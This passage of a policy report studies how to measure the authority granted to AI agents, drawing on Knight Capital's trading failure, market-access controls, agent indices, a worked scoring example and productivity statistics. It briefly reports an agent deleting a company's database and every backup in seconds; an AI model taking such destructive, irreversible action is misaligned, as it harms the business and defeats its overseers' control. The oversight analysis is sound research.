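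The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight's positions reached more than 3,000 times that amount because the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop SMARS. In this report's terms, effective authority far exceeded the granted authority that the limit described. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A company could easily make the same mistake by listing its AI agents' permissions without considering what the agents could do if they malfunctioned.

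### Checks before trades and halts during them

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, and most of it applied from July 2011. Knight therefore failed while the rule was already in force. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block three kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm over a total credit or capital limit
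- orders with a clearly wrong price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The total limits matter because many small orders can add up to a large loss. Knight's average trade of 100 shares would have looked harmless by itself. If the online shop lets its agent refund up to $100 at a time, the agent can make 500 refunds of $90 and give away $45,000. A daily limit of $1,000 would stop it after 11 refunds.

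The rule also requires regular reviews and an annual certification by the chief executive. Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, but did not certify that its controls complied. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk showed positions only after trades, and relied on a person who already knew the limits to watch the screen. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

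The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) proposed rules for automated futures trading. They would have required checks by certain automated trading firms, the brokers handling their orders and the exchanges, so that one check could catch a mistake another had missed. The CFTC (2020) withdrew the proposal.

Trading halts instead respond to price moves, regardless of who placed the orders. During the E-mini's five-second pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction set a new price. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges also introduced pauses for individual stocks, and later replaced them with price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. A halt may not trigger when losses are spread across many stocks. The SEC reports price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake, so a halt set at that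 level would probably not have stopped Knight's trading in most of them.

ESMA's final review found no fundamental problems with MiFID II's rules on algorithmic trading, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021). This is mildly reassuring, but it is hard to rule out rare failures based on a few years without a major one.

### What carries over to AI agents

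The strongest lesson from trading is to label actions when they happen. CME's markers let Haynes and Roberts compare very different products using the same rule, while researchers who inferred high-frequency trading from behaviour estimated shares that differed by a factor of nearly two. Signed requests could similarly label agents' actions on the web. Inside a company, a label should record who decided on an action, who carried it out and whether a person approved it. The online shop could then distinguish a refund the manager ordered from one the agent chose to make, even if the agent processed both.

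Trading also shows that programs can gain authority over most decisions in a market without a comparable change in GDP. If an investor buys $10,000 of existing shares and pays a $5 commission, GDP includes the broker's service but not the $10,000, whether a person or a program chose the shares. This supports Kokotajlo's argument that output is a poor measure of influence, but trading is an unusually favourable example because GDP excludes resales of existing assets, which aren't production. Much of what coding agents do is production, so their growing authority might be easier to see in output.

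In both cases, the harm happened too quickly for periodic statistics to help. The E-mini fell sharply in 13 minutes, and a quarterly survey of automated trading would have been useless to Knight's staff on the morning of 1 August. Measurements can show in advance where a limit is needed, but the limit has to take effect automatically.

Regulators had several advantages that they won't have with most AI agents. All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic platform, so a single exchange can record and pause it. Every order states what to buy or sell and how much, which makes its size easy to check. A coding agent's command to run a script might correct a spelling mistake or delete a database, and a simple limit can't separate the two because that requires examining the script.

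Mistaken trades are also easier to undo. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades from the Flash Crash, and Knight could sell shares it didn't want, although at a huge loss. Nobody can take back customer records that an agent has posted online.

It is also usually, but not always, clear who owns a trade. In what European law calls direct electronic access, a member of an exchange lets a client send orders under the member's trading code. The client can sometimes let its own clients do the same. The member must be able to tell those indirect clients' orders apart but needn't know who the clients are. ESMA found that most national regulators don't collect the number of clients with direct electronic access. Companies whose agents share a service account have a similar problem, but they often can't even tell the agents' actions apart.

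The trading precedent is therefore most useful where agents' actions pass in a standard form through a few large companies, such as card networks and cloud providers. The trial for UK financial authorities that Stein describes already monitors payment tools. Cloud providers could apply something like a trading halt to deletions. An agent deleted PocketOS's database and every backup in nine seconds, and a compulsory one-hour delay on deleting backups would have given the company time to cancel the command.

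## Combining the indicators into one index

Agents' authority has no common unit. A stock exchange can add up automated trades because every order has a price and a size, but there is no sensible way to add a credential to a merged change or a driverless mile. A single figure therefore requires a composite index, which is one score computed from several indicators by a stated rule. Several schemes already describe or score agents, but none measures the authority that agents hold across an economy.

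### What the existing schemes score

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Each product had to be available to the public, able to change things through tools, and able to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. It also needed a large following, or a developer that was prominent or worth at least $1 billion. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, including the actions it can take, the approvals it requires and how a user can stop it.

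The data came from public documents and demonstrations. Developers were asked for corrections, but the agents' behavior was not tested. No public information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were largest in the eight fields on safety, where 135 of the 240 entries had no public information.

The AI Agent Index doesn't produce an overall score. It places each agent on Feng's five levels of autonomy, often as a wide range. Claude Code, for example, spans levels 1 to 4, depending partly on whether the user turns on auto-approve. The range describes what the product allows and doesn't measure how many people use it at level 4.

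In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) graded agents by reading their orchestration code, which passes messages between the model, its tools and the user. They studied ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers rated each application as low, middle or high on five attributes. The last column of the table gives the researchers' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

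| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and its own machine | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
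| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Many ratings depend on a single setting. In AutoGen, for instance, a developer chooses whether an agent always asks for human input, asks only when it is about to finish, or never asks. Seven of the ten applications got the highest rating for autonomy from human involvement.

Reading code is safe and takes few resources because nobody has to run the agent, and Cihon and colleagues hope to extend the method to all open-source AutoGen applications. But the raters agreed least about actions, the attribute closest to privilege, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. The code also doesn't show who uses the agent or with which credentials. The same program could run with an administrator token at one company and with no token at another.

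The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) instead starts from the deployment and proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a written record of what an agent may do in one workflow. The profile lists which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited, how the company enforces these limits, any incidents, and who approved the deployment. The online shop would need two profiles if it used the same agent to answer customers and pay suppliers. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet counts agents that work together as one system.

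Of these schemes, the profile comes closest to recording the authority granted to agents. But it doesn't produce a score, and a total for an economy would require thousands of companies to fill in profiles and share them.

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would track how much power technology companies, governments, universities and the public have over one another as AI spreads, rather than the power of agents. It would cover each group's resources, how the group uses them, and how far it can change what another group does. The index is still a design without data, and a panel of experts would have to decide on its indicators. It could eventually show who gains when companies delegate work to agents, but not how much they have delegated.

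Anthropic's risk and autonomy scores don't fill the gap either, because they grade single tool calls made through its own service.

### An index for three invented agents

Suppose a regulator wants to compare three products: a calendar assistant, a refunds agent and a coding agent with access to production systems. It gives each product up to ten points on five components:

- Reach is the share of a typical customer's systems that the agent can read or change, in tenths.
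- Privilege is the most powerful operation the agent can perform: 2 for reading, 4 for adding, 6 for editing, 8 for deleting and 10 for changing other users' permissions.
- Irreversibility is the share of the kinds of action open to the agent that the customer couldn't undo within a day, in tenths.
- Unsupervised share is the proportion of the agent's actions that no person approved beforehand, in tenths.
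- Deployments is the number of digits in the number of working installations, so 50 installations score 2 and 5,000 score 4.

| Component | Calendar assistant | Refunds agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Privilege | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Irreversibility | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Unsupervised share | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Deployments | 8 (10 million) | 4 (5,000) | 2 (50) |
| **Sum** | **25** | **24** | **30** |
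| **Product** | **640** | **2,160** | **1,440** |

Adding puts the coding agent first and the refunds agent last. Multiplying puts the refunds agent first and the calendar assistant last.

The two rules differ in how far a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* calls this compensability and advises index builders to decide whether they want it. Adding the scores lets the coding agent's privileges easily make up for people approving nine-tenths of its actions. When the scores are multiplied, a single low score pulls the whole result down, as the calendar assistant's 1 for irreversibility does.

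Multiplying better reflects how harm happens, because an agent that can't change anything does no direct damage however many people use it. But it also treats a privilege score of 6 as exactly three times a score of 2, when the scores only rank the levels of privilege. If editing scored 3 instead of 6, the refunds agent's product would fall to 1,080, below the coding agent's.

The deployment score is just as arbitrary. If it used the actual number of installations instead of the number of digits in it, the calendar assistant's product would be 800 million, compared with 2.7 million for the refunds agent and 36,000 for the coding agent. That might suit a total for the whole economy, but 10 million harmless assistants would outweigh 50 agents that could each shut down a company.

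### Doubled weights and missing values

The regulator might decide that supervision matters most and count the unsupervised share twice. In a sum, that means adding its score a second time. In a product, it means squaring the score, because doubling it would double every agent's result and leave the ranking unchanged.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Coding, 30 | Calendar, 25 | Refunds, 24 |
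| Add, unsupervised share counted twice | Calendar, 35 | Coding, 31 | Refunds, 30 |
| Multiply | Refunds, 2,160 | Coding, 1,440 | Calendar, 640 |
| Multiply, unsupervised share squared | Refunds, 12,960 | Calendar, 6,400 | Coding, 1,440 |
| Multiply, irreversibility squared | Coding, 11,520 | Refunds, 10,800 | Calendar, 640 |

Each agent ranks first under at least one rule, so the choice of rule alone can change which agent comes first. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) includes uncertainty and sensitivity analysis among the steps for building an index. These analyses vary such choices to see how much the results change. A regulator that published only one row of this table would be withholding most of its findings.

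A missing value can do even more damage. Suppose the coding agent's developer doesn't report how many actions go unsupervised. The regulator has to put something in the empty cell:

| Value used for the unsupervised share | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the true value | 30 | 1,440 |
| 0, because the developer reported nothing | 29 | 0 |
| 8, the average of the other two agents | 37 | 11,520 |
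| 10, the worst case | 39 | 14,400 |

The coding agent has the highest sum whichever value the regulator uses for unreported data, but its product can be the lowest or the highest of the three, depending on that value. Using zero rewards developers for reporting nothing. Assuming the worst gives them a reason to report, but it penalizes a small company that never kept the logs.

Missing information would be a constant problem, since Staufer and colleagues found no public information for many fields. They marked these fields "None found" and used "None" where they had confirmed that something was absent. An index needs the same distinction, because an agent without a published safety test may still have passed one.

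### Four weaknesses of a single score

One fact can raise several components at once. Much of the coding agent's score could come from a single administrator token, which is dangerous but gets counted three times because it widens the agent's reach, raises its privilege and lets it take more actions that nobody can undo. If the developer replaced that token with one that only allowed edits to code, reach might fall to 5, privilege to 6 and irreversibility to 4, and the sum would drop from 30 to 18.

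Agents that call other agents create a similar problem. The World Economic Forum points out that an agent can't delegate authority it doesn't hold, so the agent it calls should act only within the permissions both have. If an agent that may refund up to $100 calls a payments agent that may refund up to $1,000, the limit for the pair is still $100, not the $1,100 you would get by adding their limits.

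Definitions also change between editions. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems in its first edition, 18 of them from academic laboratories. The second edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covered fewer than half as many because it was limited to prominent, general-purpose products. In the first edition, 19% of systems had a public safety policy, and in the second, half referred to a safety framework. Large companies are more likely to publish such documents, so the new selection could explain much of the rise.

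Much of the data would have to come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. AI developers want their products to look well supervised, while security companies sell more when buyers are worried. There is no reason to expect these opposing biases to cancel out, and a single score doesn't show which numbers came from whom. Outsiders often can't get companies to correct the data either. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to check the entries on their agents, and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

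Finally, once a score affects sales or regulation, companies will improve it the cheapest way they can. The refunds agent's developer could add an approval prompt that covers 90% of refunds. The product of the agent's scores would then fall from 2,160 to 360, even if employees clicked "approve" without reading the requests.

The coding agent's developer could also split it into three agents, each reaching a third of the systems. Each would have a sum of 24 and a product of 480, below the calendar assistant on both measures, although together they could do as much damage as the original agent. Counting cooperating agents as one system, as the authorisation profile does, would stop the split from lowering the scores.

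### A dashboard or one number

The alternative is a dashboard, which displays the indicators separately. Each keeps its own unit and source, and a missing value leaves a gap instead of distorting everything else. A dashboard is also easier to act on than a single total, because it shows a manager where to start. If the coding agent's total of 30 includes 10 for privilege and 1 for unsupervised share, she can see from the separate scores that its safety depends heavily on the people approving its actions, so she should check how well they do it.

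The case for a single index is that few people will follow seven indicators every quarter. The Human Development Index, which combines income with health and education, helped move debate about development beyond economic output, something a table of separate statistics might not have done. The builders of a composite index also have to state their weights. When indicators are published separately, readers apply their own unstated weights, and companies can quote whichever indicator makes them look best, as they already can when reporting how much of their code AI writes.

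A dashboard is better than a single index for now, because the index's weights would be guesses and too many values are missing. The weights could be based on evidence if regulators collected enough incident reports to test which indicators predict harm.

Instead of a composite index, regulators could publish the number of irreversible actions that agents take each month without a person's approval as the headline number. This count has a clear unit, needs no weights, and can be added up across companies. It would miss an administrator token that no agent has used yet, so it should appear beside the number of live deployments that could take such actions. Together, the two numbers would cover exercised authority and at least part of effective authority.

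### A minimum data set

Most of what either approach needs fits into seven items that companies could report every quarter:

| Item | What to report | Who can report it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | Agent systems with working credentials on the last day of the quarter | Companies using agents |
| Reach | Systems and accounts each deployment can read, and those it can change | Companies using agents |
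| Privilege | Deployments by the most powerful operation allowed, from reading to changing permissions | Companies using agents |
| Irreversible actions | Number taken, by type, and as a share of all actions | AI developers and companies using agents |
| Supervision | Irreversible actions approved by a person, by another AI system or by nobody | AI developers and companies using agents |
| Overreach | Actions beyond the granted authority, per million actions | AI developers and companies using agents |
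| Coverage | Share of known deployments behind each figure, and the reason for any gap | Everyone who reports |

Companies that keep authorisation profiles would already have some of this information, and the World Economic Forum suggests basing a registry of agents on those profiles. But a profile records what a company intends to allow, so the figures for reach and privilege should come from testing what the credentials can actually do.

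When an AI developer and its customer both report the same action, they should attach the same deployment number so that the regulator counts the action once. Reports should also name the model and state its default approval setting, since changing the default can suddenly shift the supervision figures.

Regulators would have to write the definitions, especially of what counts as irreversible, and publish totals that don't expose individual companies. They could check a random sample of reports by reading the agents' code, as Cihon and colleagues did, and comparing it with the logs. Whenever they changed a definition, they should publish at least one quarter's figures under both the old and new definitions, so that readers could distinguish changes in agents' authority from the effects of the new definition.

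## Whether integration is outpacing economic statistics

Governments don't yet collect figures on what agents are allowed to do, but they do track how many firms use AI and how much the economy produces. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed this evidence for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and found that firms are taking up AI quickly, but most use it lightly or not at all. AI's effects on productivity growth seem small so far, and the recent pickup in US productivity probably comes from causes that predate generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code).

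The paper, published in November, is preliminary work by staff economists, not the central bank's official view. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it can't show the effects of later changes, such as Anthropic's August decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. About 18% said yes at the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), and the share has since risen to about 22% on the same question. Earlier figures aren't comparable because the bureau changed its method in late 2025.

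Other surveys give much higher shares. 智通财经's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a news report on the Federal Reserve paper, gives a range of 58% to 78% and attributes the differences to wording, samples and weighting. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports 69% in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

Counting firms rather than employees can by itself produce a gap this large. Suppose an economy has 90 shops with five employees each and ten companies with 500 each. If all ten companies and eight of the shops use AI, 18% of firms use it, but 92% of employees work at a firm that does.

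AI use is also much lighter than adoption figures suggest. More than 40% of US workers use AI at work, but only about 10% do so every day, and firms tend to use it in a few functions such as IT and marketing. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot* reports that people use AI in just under 6% of working hours.

None of these figures measures how much authority firms give AI agents. The Census survey counts a firm that asked a chatbot to reword one email the same as a firm whose agents have administrator access. The hours employees spend using AI are also a poor guide, because an agent that handles refunds overnight probably adds nothing to them.

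The consultancy McKinsey found in 2026 that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings was flat. Wider use of AI hasn't yet led a larger share of firms to report an effect, though the effects could still be growing at firms that already report them.

### The dispute over productivity in 2025

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.7% in 2025. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* put the figure at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. The first official figure was 2.2%, compared with 3.0% in 2024 and 2.0% in 2023, according to CME Group. That is slightly closer to Mint's estimate, and it means growth slowed in 2025 even though agents were becoming more common.

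In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025, which raised measured productivity. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, took this as a sign that AI's gains were reaching the national figures. He may be right, but the revision doesn't show why people produced as much as they did in fewer hours.

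Mint offers several other explanations. Heavy spending on data centres raises output while firms are building them, whether or not anyone uses AI productively. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero without such investment. Tighter immigration policy also removed many workers from less productive industries such as farming, which can raise average output per worker without making anyone more productive. If 50 people each produce $100 an hour and another 50 each produce $40, the average is $70. If ten of the second group leave, the average rises to about $73.

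More recent data haven't settled the dispute. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a rise of only 2.1% over the year to that quarter. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But late 2019 was about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI agents can't explain all of the improvement.

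Realtid cites an estimate that AI has so far contributed 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. Brynjolfsson's and Mint's figures for total productivity growth in 2025 differ by 0.8 points, which is more than AI's entire estimated contribution. National productivity statistics are therefore too imprecise to detect an effect of this size.

Comparing industries is more promising. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) grouped US industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes information and finance, but the trends in all the groups had been fairly steady. A widening gap would be better evidence of an AI effect. Soto and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks elsewhere in a firm may cancel out gains on single tasks. Similarly, there is clearer evidence that coding agents have increased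 merged code changes than that they have increased useful features.

### Delegating refunds without adding output

Even perfect output statistics could fail to show a transfer of authority to AI agents. GDP is the sum of the value added by each business, meaning its sales minus its purchases from other businesses.

Suppose the online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month, and a clerk decides them all. The shop then pays $1,000 a month for an agent that recommends decisions for her to approve. Later the shop lets the agent decide alone, and the clerk moves to other work that doesn't affect sales. The agent makes the same decisions she would have made. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the AI company buys nothing from other businesses.

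| Each month | Clerk decides | Agent recommends, clerk approves | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests decided without a person | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Shop's sales after refunds | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Shop's purchases from other businesses | $350,000 | $351,000 | $351,000 |
| Shop's value added | $150,000 | $149,000 | $149,000 |
| AI company's value added | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
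| Contribution to GDP | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The agent goes from having no control over refunds to deciding all of them, while GDP stays the same. The AI service doesn't add to GDP because it is an input to what the shop sells. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) point out in *Measuring the AI Economy* that national accounts treat most AI production this way. If the AI company were abroad, the shop's country would record $1,000 less GDP.

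Gross output, which also counts sales between businesses, would rise by $1,000. Counting these sales makes it more useful for tracking AI companies, which already account for a noticeable fraction of the US software industry's gross output, according to Carollo and colleagues. But gross output would rise when the shop bought the agent, not when the shop let the agent decide alone. The last two columns of the table differ only in who makes the decision, which the accounts don't record.

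Delegation can still raise output or productivity indirectly. If the clerk leaves, the shop produces the same amount with fewer hours of labor. If she finds another job, GDP rises by whatever she produces there. Faster refunds might also attract customers. But a company can hand over authority without any of these effects following.

AI can also raise GDP without any change in agents' authority. Announced plans for new US data centres exceeded $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. About half of data-centre spending goes on imports, which don't count towards US GDP, but the rest counts.

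### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Firms usually have to reorganise their work before a new technology pays off. Measured productivity may therefore fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Brookings' *Counting AI* explains that firms build datasets, tests and working routines for AI, but national accounts treat most of the cost as an ordinary expense. The accounts then show the money or time spent but not the asset it produced.

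Suppose the shop's staff work 10,000 hours a year and produce $1.8 million of value added, or $180 an hour. In the first year with the agent, they spend 500 of those hours writing refund rules and testing the agent, and value added falls by 5% to $1.71 million. Measured productivity drops to $171 an hour. If the accounts counted the rules and tests as an investment worth $90,000, measured productivity would stay at $180 an hour.

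Two years later, the same staff produce $1.87 million in the same number of hours. Measured productivity is 9% above its low point but only 4% above where it started. Ignoring the investment makes the technology look worse than it is at first and better than it is later.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that US executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI at their firms than the measured gains. This is consistent with the early part of the curve, but the executives may also be too optimistic.

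Patria.cz's *Víkendář* says that most ordinary firms pay for AI by subscription and record it as a current cost. More capital per worker, which was crucial to the productivity revival of the 1990s, accounted for only about 15% of the short-run productivity gain that the survey attributes to AI. Treating a subscription as an expense is largely correct, since the firm uses the service as it pays for it. National accounts are more likely to miss the work of reorganising around AI, which is an asset.

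The precedent of computers is encouraging for people who expect a boom. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics (Fortune, 2026), and productivity did pick up in the following decade. But while productivity is still low, a delayed success looks the same as a failure. Evidence for the J-curve would have to come from firms that reorganised early and later pulled ahead of similar firms that didn't.

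Federal Reserve officials also disagree about how quickly the gains will come. In Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*, Philip Jefferson says AI will raise productive capacity "substantially but gradually". Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact, steers clear of its inflation* that Kevin Warsh, the chair, is more optimistic than many of his colleagues and thinks AI could speed up innovation itself.

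### Proposals for counting AI

In a Bank of Canada staff paper, Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate measure called AI GDP. They imagine that all American data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that trades with the rest of the economy. In 2025 the island trained models worth about $110 billion and sold AI services worth $164 billion. Subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour leaves an AI GDP of about $251 billion, less than 1% of US GDP. The estimates are rough, partly because Korinek and McKelvey had to assume that companies split their computing power equally between running models and developing them.

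AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2025 at current prices, and by more than 2,600% after adjusting for quality. The difference comes mainly from falling prices. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell by about 94% a year, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much. Spending also rose about 2.4-fold, so the adjusted output of running models rose roughly 39-fold. Model development grew more slowly, which made the overall increase smaller.

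At 2023 prices, this puts AI GDP in 2025 at $31 trillion, about the size of the entire US economy. AI clearly didn't add that much to consumption or investment. The adjustment uses benchmark scores, but the shop's refunds don't become proportionally more valuable when its model scores better or costs less. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that full pass-through would have added four percentage points to US growth in 2025, which they treat as an upper bound.

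They also don't claim that mismeasurement of AI is already large enough to change the headline figures materially. They are mostly concerned about the future. Computers made workers more productive, so people's time limited the gains, but AI might replace workers and remove that limit. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in other roles.

Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index based on how much text and other material AI systems process. AI companies already measure this in tokens, which are roughly fragments of words. Under the proposal, they would convert their figures to a common unit and report totals by industry and region, without naming customers. The index would distinguish a firm that uses AI once every two weeks from one that uses it constantly, which the Census question can't do.

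Neither proposal measures authority. Summarising a long contract may take 100,000 tokens, while a command to delete a database takes perhaps ten. AI companies could make the index much more useful by also reporting how many action-tool calls ran without a person's approval.

Brookings also wants national accounts to include "intangible liabilities", such as the risk of cyberattacks. An agent's forgotten administrator token is a good example. The accounts record no cost to the shop until someone misuses the token, and repairing the damage may even add to GDP.

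### Growth rates and common denominators

Almost any new indicator of agents' authority will pass a test that only requires it to grow faster than GDP. Suppose agents at a large retailer decide 10 of 100,000 refund requests one year and 100 of 100,000 the next. The number they decide has risen by 900%, while GDP has grown by perhaps 2%, but they still decide only 0.1% of requests. A fairer test is whether agents' share of a fixed total has reached a level that matters.

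The table applies this test to indicators from the earlier evidence on code, tools, web traffic, payments and vehicles.

| Indicator | Change | Latest level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | From low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months | Over 80% of lines | Passes for authorship at one AI company |
| Pull requests without human review at the company He and colleagues studied | From 11% to 32% in about two years | 32% of pull requests | Passes at one company |
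| Action tools in the public MCP servers Stein studied | From 27% to 65% in 15 months | 65% of downloads | Passes for what developers install |
| MCP infrastructure at Salt Security's customers | From 16.7% to 21.6% in seven months | 21.6% of customers | Unclear |
| Agent traffic on HUMAN Security's network | Up 7,851% in a year | 1.7% of AI-driven traffic | Fails |
| x402 payments on Base | From almost nothing to 136.7 million payments | At most $20.3 million of genuine demand in 280 days | Fails |
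| Waymo's driverless miles | Up 18% in a quarter in California | Under one in 10,000 US vehicle miles in February 2026 | Fails |

All of the indicators that pass are about software. The review figures from He and colleagues come closest to measuring the authority that agents exercise, although the company studied pushed unusually hard for AI use.

The share of Salt's customers with MCP infrastructure rose by about 29%, while the Census measure of AI use rose by about 22% over roughly the same period. The difference is hard to judge because the two samples are very different and a small change in either figure could reverse which grew faster. Outside software, there is little sign that connections for agents are spreading much faster than ordinary AI use.

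The failures show that very high growth rates aren't evidence that agents have taken over a large part of an activity, though the authority involved may still be important.

Agents' authority seems to be outpacing the official statistics in parts of the software industry, where some shares have risen by tens of percentage points while the Census measure rose by about four points. The evidence doesn't support the same claim for the economy as a whole.

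### Missed effects or few effects

Agents' growing authority in software has had little measured effect on productivity. The statistics may miss real effects, or agents may not yet have changed output much.

Brookings gives good reasons to expect economic statistics to miss some effects of AI, including those of free AI services and of improvements to software whose price stays the same. But economists who studied the productivity slowdown of the internet era found that mismeasurement, though real, was too small to explain it, and Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion.

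Company earnings help separate the two explanations. A firm whose agents greatly cut costs or win customers should see this in its own accounts, even if statisticians adjust software prices badly. McKinsey's flat share therefore suggests that most firms have seen little benefit so far. This evidence isn't conclusive, because competition may pass the gains to customers as lower prices or better service, and a firm that is still reorganising has the costs but not yet the benefits. Given this evidence and the light use that Carollo and colleagues describe, though, the better explanation for most firms is that agents have had few effects.

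This explanation applies only to output. In the refund case, the agent has taken over every decision without affecting sales, and the statisticians miss nothing. This shows that authority can grow before output, as Kokotajlo's argument requires, but not that it is doing so across the economy.

The Census Bureau could measure this delegation of authority fairly cheaply by adding a question to its survey, such as "In the last two weeks, did an AI system make a payment, change a customer's record or alter live software without a person approving it first?" The answers would have the same sample and denominator as the Bureau's AI adoption series. If the share answering yes rose from 2% to 10% while general AI use rose from 22% to 25%, firms would be delegating authority to AI much faster than they were adopting it. Researchers could then compare the later sales and productivity of firms that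 answered yes with those of similar firms that answered no, which would help show whether the delegation had affected output.
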